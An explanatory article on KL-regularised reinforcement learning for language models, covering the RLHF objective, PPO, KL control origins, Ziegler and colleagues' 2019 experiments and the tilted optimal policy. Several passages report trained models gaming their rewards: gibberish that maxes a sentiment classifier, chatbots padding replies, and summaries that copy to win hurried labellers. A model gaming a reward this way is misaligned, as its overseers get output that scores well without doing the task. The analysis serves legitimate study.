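# KL-regularised reinforcement learning for language models: from Ziegler et al. to soft Q-learning for text

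## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty?

KL-regularised reinforcement learning adjusts a trained language model so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality while staying close to what the model produced before. Each finished text receives a reward, a number that measures its quality. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour, and is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF, present in most implementations. He adds that many developers who train models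 to reason on checkable problems switch it off.

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with OpenAI's GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, such a model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary; a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole completion $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

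$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a language model already has that form. Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen copy that is usually the model from which training started.

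The reward $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of texts, or from a program that checks an answer. Either way it usually scores the completion as a whole. A summary gets one number, and nothing in that number tells which of its hundred words earned it. The expected reward is the average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and completions sampled from the policy. KL-regularised training maximises that average minus a penalty:

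$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues fixed this scale by normalising their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs.

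### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of texts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over texts sampled from $P$, of the log of how much likelier each text is under $P$ than under $Q$. The log ratio can be negative for a single text, but the average never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ in probability. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats on continuations 24 tokens long. A typical continuation is then about $e^8$, or 3,000, times likelier under the trained policy than under the reference, which works out to a third of a nat, or a factor of 1.4, per token.

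The order of the two arguments matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C, to which the reference gives probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Here are three policies and their divergences from it, in nats:

| Policy (A, B, C) | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 |

The last row contains the term $0.01\cdot\log(0.01/0)$, which is infinite. A policy that gives C any probability therefore has an infinite penalty, which no finite reward can offset. For this reason, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) requires in its definition of KL that $Q$ be positive wherever $P$ is. In practice the penalty is usually finite, because the final layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, and few texts are strictly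 impossible unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. But the penalty can still be large. A policy that always produces a text to which the reference gives a probability of $e^{-200}$ loses close to $200\beta$ in reward.

In the middle row, the policy has dropped completion B altogether, yet the penalty is only 0.105 nats. The penalty averages over the policy's own samples, which never include B, so B's absence shows up only indirectly, through the extra probability that A has gained. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. The reverse is true of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the reference's samples.

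$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is commonly called the reverse KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ the forward KL. Lambert uses "reverse" in this sense for the RLHF penalty, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ "reverse". Because usage varies, the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name.

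Suppose completion B has a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, so raising B's probability above its reference value increases both the expected reward and the KL penalty. The reference scores $J = 0.1$. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that splits evenly between A and B scores $0.5 - 0.511 = -0.011$, which is lower than the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same policy scores 0.449, and a policy that always produces B has a KL of $\log 10 \approx 2.303$ nats and scores $1 - 0.230 = 0.770$. The exact maximiser for any $\beta$ is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

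### One choice or a chain of choices

So far we have treated a completion as a single choice among all possible completions. In this sequence-level view, the problem is a contextual bandit, in which a context arrives (the prompt), the policy selects one action (the whole completion) and receives a reward, and the episode ends. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the KL-regularised objective in this form, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. There are about $10^{113}$ possible actions for a 24-token continuation in GPT-2's vocabulary.

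A language model generates text one token at a time rather than choosing among complete texts. The token-level view treats generation as a Markov decision process, a sequence of states in which each action yields a reward and leads to a new state. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) defines the state $s_t$ as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old one with the token appended. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit, when it becomes the score for the whole text.

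Practitioners mix the two views freely. *From r to Q* (2024) points to what looks like a contradiction in standard RLHF: the reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses, as in a bandit problem, while the optimisation runs token by token. As far as the objective goes the contradiction is only apparent, and the reason is a standard identity, the chain rule for KL divergence. Its proof takes two lines. Because the probability of a text is a product over tokens, the log ratio of two such probabilities is a sum:

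$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Now average both sides over texts sampled from $\pi$. For a given state $s_t$, averaging the $t$-th term over the next token yields, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

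*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the same argument with every sum written out. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) notes that the argument also holds for completions of different lengths, provided the vocabulary includes the end-of-sequence token.

The subscript $y\sim\pi$ means that differences between the models' next-token distributions are weighted by how often the policy reaches each prefix. Imagine two-token texts. For the first token, the policy chooses "a" with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.5, which contributes 0.368 nats. After "a" the two models agree, and after "b" their next-token distributions differ by 1 nat. The policy reaches "b" with probability 0.1, so the sequence KL is $0.368 + 0.1 = 0.468$ nats. If the second term used prefixes from the reference, the disagreement after "b" would contribute 0.5 nats instead of 0.1.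 Forward KL also splits into token terms, but along texts that the reference generates. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that the direction of a sequence-level KL determines which model's texts supply the prefixes, whereas a loss defined token by token can pair either direction with any source of text and need not correspond to a sequence-level divergence.

The example also shows that each token affects the penalties on later tokens, in addition to incurring its own. By choosing "a", the policy avoids the place where it differs from the reference.

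The equivalence of the two views follows once the penalty is part of the reward. In the token-level view, charge each token $\beta$ times its log ratio and pay out $r(x,y)$ at the end. The total for a text is

$$r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and the right-hand side is the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues assigned to the completion as a whole. Every text has the same total in both views, so every policy has the same $J$, and the best policy is the same. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state the condition for this: there must be no discounting. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the final reward of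 a 200-token answer would shrink to 0.135 of its value, while the penalties on its opening tokens would count almost in full. Short answers would gain for no good reason. Ziegler and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, and Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations do the same. He expects that discounting may return for agents that call tools and browse the web, where the steps are separate decisions with consequences of their own.

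The equivalence also requires summing the KL over tokens. Some training methods penalise the average KL per token instead. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses such an average and warns that it differs from the sum when length varies. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a total KL of 10 nats and a 200-token answer has 20, but the average is 0.1 for both.

### Policy gradients and PPO

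None of this explains how to find a good policy. No computer can sum over $10^{113}$ completions, so training relies on samples. The basic tool is the policy gradient. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $R$ for the reward of a text after the KL charge. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the objective is itself an average over the policy's own texts:

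$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

$R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the log ratio, but that dependence contributes zero to the gradient on average because probabilities always sum to one. Training samples completions, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The raw gradient estimate is very noisy. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, each update pushes up the probability of every text in the batch, and only small differences in reward distinguish good texts from bad ones. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token removes much of the noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. A common baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the expected total reward from state $s_t$ onwards. $Q(s_t,y_t)$ is the expected total reward after choosing token $y_t$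 in that state. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the refinement that Ziegler and colleagues used. Generating text is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after one step the batch no longer comes from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, weight each sampled action by the ratio $\rho_t$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and maximise the average of

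$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip confines the ratio to the interval shown. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82, against −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. PPO needs a second network, or a second output on the same one, to estimate $V$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later variant common in reasoning training, does without it: it samples several completions per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average.

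Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in place of clipping. They too called its coefficient $\beta$, so it is easy to confuse with the penalty in $J$. Their penalty measures the distance from the previous version of the policy, which changes with every batch, so it limits the size of each step but not how far the model can move over many steps. The penalty in the RLHF objective measures the distance from one model that stays fixed throughout training, and it changes which policy is best.

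## Where did the method come from, and what did Ziegler and colleagues find?

The KL penalty comes from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time at the lowest cost. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves randomly from state to state without control. A controller can rescale the probabilities of the moves arbitrarily, but it can't make an impossible move possible. Each step has a cost $q$ for the current state, plus the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled move probabilities.

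Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair unless the controller biases it. Leaving it fair costs 0.5 on average. Always forcing tails costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in KL, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

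Todorov chose KL largely because it made the mathematics easier. Control problems usually come down to a Bellman equation, which relates the lowest achievable cost from each state to the lowest achievable costs from the states that can follow it. The equation is hard to solve because it contains a minimisation over every possible action. With a KL cost, that minimisation has an exact solution on paper. Write $v(i)$ for the lowest expected future cost from state $i$, $p_{ij}$ for the uncontrolled probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $z(i)=e^{-v(i)}$. The Bellman equation then becomes linear:

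$$z(i)=e^{-q(i)}\sum_j p_{ij}\,z(j).$$

Standard linear algebra can solve this even for large systems. Todorov used it to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times faster than dynamic programming.

Kappen had found a similar shortcut in 2005 for systems that move continuously under random noise. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) combined the two results under the name KL control and applied the penalty to whole trajectories instead of single steps. The best distribution over trajectories is then the uncontrolled one, multiplied by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ and rescaled to sum to one. This is the tilted distribution, with trajectories in place of texts and costs in place of rewards.

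Text fits this framework better than most machines do. Todorov's controller can set the probability of every next state directly. A language model can do this because the next token determines the next state, but the motors of a robot arm cannot. The bigger difference is that the reference for text is a trained language model, which contains knowledge worth keeping, whereas in control the reference describes how a system behaves when left alone.

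### Melodies, molecules and chat

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, a paper they first posted in 2016, used KL control for this second purpose. They had trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies were dull, and 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. So they wrote a reward based on rules from a textbook on composition: stay in key, resolve large leaps, repeat motifs, don't keep hitting the same note. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from the songs. Their objective was

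$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the original network as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Multiplying by $c$ gives the objective $J$ with $\beta = c$. They used $\beta = 0.5$ for the melodies.

They optimised it with Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the value of each possible next note, and compared three versions. The simplest adds the reference's log-probability for each note to the reward and runs ordinary Q-learning. This leaves out the $-\log\pi$ part of the KL term, which favours variety, so the optimal policy always picks the same note in the same situation. To get varied melodies anyway, the researchers sampled each note with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Ψ-learning includes the $-\log\pi$ part, so its optimal policy is stochastic. G-learning has the same optimum as Ψ-learning, but its network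 learns only a correction $G$ to the reference, and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot e^{G}$.

| Measure | Original network | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

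A fourth network, trained on the rules alone, lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. All three penalised versions scored higher. In a listening study with 192 ratings, people preferred each penalised version to the original network, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning.

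The study did not include the rules-only network, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Listeners also did not distinguish between Q-learning and Ψ-learning, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the variety term. The researchers discounted future rewards by half at every note, so a reward eight notes ahead counted for 0.4% of its value. With such steep discounting, the training no longer matches the objective for whole melodies.

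They then applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters. The share of strings that encoded a valid molecule rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. The model could exploit the reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties by hand to rule these out. The final model still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attributed this partly to carbon already being very likely under the original network, and a KL penalty offers little protection against an exploit that is already likely under the reference model.

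In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on a fixed log of 14,232 exchanges with people. Most of the reward came from the users' reactions, such as positive sentiment and the number of words they typed. Without a penalty, a bot learned to ask a question at every turn and to fill every reply to the 30-token limit, with lines like "where did you say to me?" With a penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Ratings summed over five seven-point scales were 11.9 for an unpenalised bot and 14.7 for the best penalised one. The penalised bots drew better reactions from users than the reference model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers attributed this to their rewards, which covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

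### The recipe of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from these two papers and changed most of the rest of the method. They replaced the recurrent network with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and the hand-written reward with one learned from human choices.

For each prompt, GPT-2 generated four texts, and a labeller hired through the company Scale AI picked the best. An earlier version had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their standards drifted over time. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusted it to make the labeller's choice $b$ likely under the formula

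$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

If four texts score 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the predicted probability that the labeller picks the top one is 0.61.

The researchers then used PPO to train the policy on 2 million sampled texts. No task had more than 60,000 human choices, so there were at least 33 sampled texts for every choice. In some runs, labellers kept comparing texts from the current policy during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the choices collected so far. They called this online data collection. In offline runs, labellers saw only texts from the original model.

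Written out as three terms, the reward after the KL charge was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. First, it acts as an entropy bonus. The term $-\beta\log\pi$ gives a higher reward to texts that the policy rarely produces, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many texts. Second, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Third, it is part of the task definition in the style tasks. Labellers judged only whether a continuation had the target style, such as being happy, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

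### Sentiment, gibberish and a flipped sign

The researchers began with a case where they knew the true reward. They replaced human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was its log odds that a text is positive. The policy continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Training it with a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as training it directly on the classifier's reward.

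Knowing the reward also let them estimate the best result that any policy could achieve at a given KL. The best policy is a reweighting of the reference, so they sampled many continuations from the reference and reweighted those. After 2 million training texts, the number used in the main experiments, PPO still fell well short of this limit, although longer training closed most of the gap. The policies in the main experiments were therefore probably not the ones that maximise $J$. For the same distance from GPT-2, a better optimiser could have earned more reward. (The comparison works only at moderate KL. Texts typical of a policy 20 nats away would turn up roughly once in 500 million samples from the reference.)

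When they removed the penalty, the policy stopped producing coherent language. They print two samples for each of three prompts, and all six contain the string "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such texts an average score of about 8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

In another run the researchers kept an entropy bonus but left out the $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ term, which favours text that is likely under the reference model. The samples became a little more varied, with words like "instantly" and "overwhelmingly", but they were still gibberish and scored just as high. So the fluency of the penalised models came from the $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ term. An entropy bonus rewards a random string as readily as an unusual but well-formed sentence.

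Using choices made by real labellers, the team trained one model to write "positive and happy" continuations and another to write "vividly descriptive" ones. An automatic rule adjusted $\beta$ during training to aim for a KL of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the original in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Raising the number of choices to 20,000 made no clear difference, and neither did online data collection.

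Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one rewarded by the review classifier in 77% of cases. All these percentages come from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such an evaluation shows only that the model has learned to please those labellers.

The printed samples give some idea of how much the text can change when the tuned model's KL divergence from the original is 10 nats. One excerpt ends with three people walking up to the counter of a police station. An officer smiles at them in all three of the tuned model's continuations, while none of the original model's three mentions a smile.

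One accident during this work was more revealing than many of the planned experiments. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper's description is terse. Judging by the outcome, the two reversals cancelled for the penalty and the policy ended up maximising something like

$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

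Training pushed the model towards the texts that labellers would like least, while still penalising any departure from natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers can pull to stop a Toyota production line.

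The penalty worked as intended in this case, but it made the result worse because it kept the text fluent regardless of the aim the text served. When a model trained without a penalty fails, the failure is obvious from a single sample. A penalised model with a bad reward can produce well-written text that serves the wrong goal, and someone has to read it with that goal in mind to notice.

### The summaries that copied

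Summarisation produced a subtler version of the same problem. The researchers used CNN and Daily Mail news articles, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for the news articles and 0.03 for the Reddit posts, and collected 60,000 human choices online for each dataset.

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues called these figures worrisome. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A program that simply copies the first three sentences beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and by 60% to 40% on news.

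The model copied with some skill. Many Reddit posts open with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay", and the model copied the opening words of those posts only 0.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for Reddit posts in general. The untuned model avoided such openings too, so the training may have added little here.

Copying had one real advantage, which was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supports:

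| Model | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Trained on human choices | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Supervised (trained to imitate human summaries) | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised, then trained on human choices | 11/30 | 20/30 |

The researchers told labellers to penalise false statements but not copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and because those summaries tended to be accurate, training reinforced the habit. This explains why labellers preferred copied text to summaries from the other models, which often got facts wrong, but not why they also preferred it to the human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers disagreed with the labellers and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attribute the labellers' preference to a desire to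 work fast, which led them to follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

Why didn't the KL penalty prevent this? Part of the answer is that copying was cheap. According to OpenAI, 3.7% of the sentences in the untuned model's Reddit summaries already came straight from the post. Suppose a policy raises that share to 71% and changes nothing else about how it writes. The KL cost per sentence is

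$$0.71\log\frac{0.71}{0.037}+0.29\log\frac{0.29}{0.963}\approx 1.75\ \text{nats},$$

which at $\beta = 0.03$ takes 0.05 off the reward. With rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, even a slight preference for copying among the labellers would outweigh the charge. The same calculation for news, where copying rose from about 8% to 98% and $\beta$ was higher, gives a cost of roughly 0.23 per sentence.

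A larger $\beta$ would have reduced the copying, but it would also have limited everything else the model learned from the labellers. The penalty measures distance from GPT-2, and a sentence copied from the source is ordinary text by that measure. The labellers saw the copied summaries throughout training and kept choosing them, so the copying did not come from the reward model giving nonsense scores to unfamiliar text, which is the problem the penalty was meant to limit. The error was in what people rewarded, which a penalty for leaving the reference policy cannot correct.

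The starting model affected how much the summaries copied. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to imitate human summaries before training it on human choices, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Labellers preferred the model that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

### From summaries to instructions

The following year, an OpenAI team that included several of the same people fixed the problems with labelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

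Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalised reward as in 2019, but their reference was a model already trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. They gave only two purposes for the KL term, to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the output near text that the reward model had seen. They no longer needed it to define the task, since labellers now judged the summary as a whole. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. They also found that optimising too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

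*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method from summaries to written instructions of all kinds. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were the forerunners of ChatGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the training as applying the KL penalty at every token, again with a supervised model as the reference. The main version also mixed pretraining text into the updates. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

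## Which policy does the objective ask for?

For each prompt, $J$ has exactly one best policy, and the formula for it doesn't depend on the training algorithm. To derive it, take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(y)$, one for each possible completion, and they must sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ builds that constraint into the objective:

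$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-\mu\Big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\mu=0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every text, the reward minus the KL charge must be the same for every text too. If one text had a higher net reward than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise $J$. Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $\mu$ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the tilted distribution:

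$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$J$ is strictly concave in the probabilities, so there is no other maximum.

A different route needs no calculus and yields more. Taking logs in the formula and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in $J$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels:

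$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best possible score is $\beta\log Z$, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) both show this. Unlike the KL in the penalty, which measures distance from the starting point, this KL measures distance to the target. If a network can't represent $\pi^*$, its best setting is whichever one has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

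### Four texts

Suppose a prompt has four possible completions, Ax, Ay, Bx and By, with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1, 0 and 2. At $\beta=1$ the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ are 0.3, 0.815, 0.3 and 0.739. They add up to $Z=2.154$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the second row of this table:

| β | Ax | Ay | Bx | By | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
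|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.379 | 0.139 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.268 | 0.036 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each text is two tokens long, and computing soft values one token at a time gives the same numbers. At $\beta=1$ the best score is $\log 2.154=0.77$. The reference policy incurs no penalty and scores 0.50, and the gap of 0.27 is its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

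Ax and Bx have equal rewards, so they stay equally likely in every row. Wherever the reward makes no distinction, $\pi^*$ keeps the proportions of the reference. For texts with different rewards, the log-odds move by the difference in reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}+\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

The text By starts out a third as likely as Ay but earns one more unit of reward. At $\beta=1$, this multiplies its odds relative to Ay by 2.72, just short of the factor of 3 required to overtake it. By becomes the most likely text only when $\beta$ falls below $1/\log 3\approx 0.91$. Even though the rewards are known exactly, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ still produces a text with zero reward 28% of the time.

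A text with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies the reference probability by a factor. If the rewards span a range $R$, that factor is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000, so a text with a reference probability of $e^{-200}$ remains extremely unlikely even if it has the highest reward.

Resetting the reference policy between rounds of training loosens the KL penalty, even if $\beta$ never changes. Suppose a run reaches $\pi^*$, and a second run uses $\pi^*$ as its reference, with the same reward and the same $\beta$. The second tilt multiplies the first, so the result is the policy that a single run from the original reference would have given with $\beta/2$. For example, two rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ give the policy in the 0.25 row.

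Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, since the constant cancels in $Z$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this fact. The difficulty with using the formula directly is $Z$, which is a sum over every possible text. But $\beta\log Z$ is itself a constant for each prompt, and when people compare two answers to one prompt, the standard model of their choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Writing each reward in terms of its optimal policy therefore removes $Z$ altogether. Given a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the method minimises

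$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

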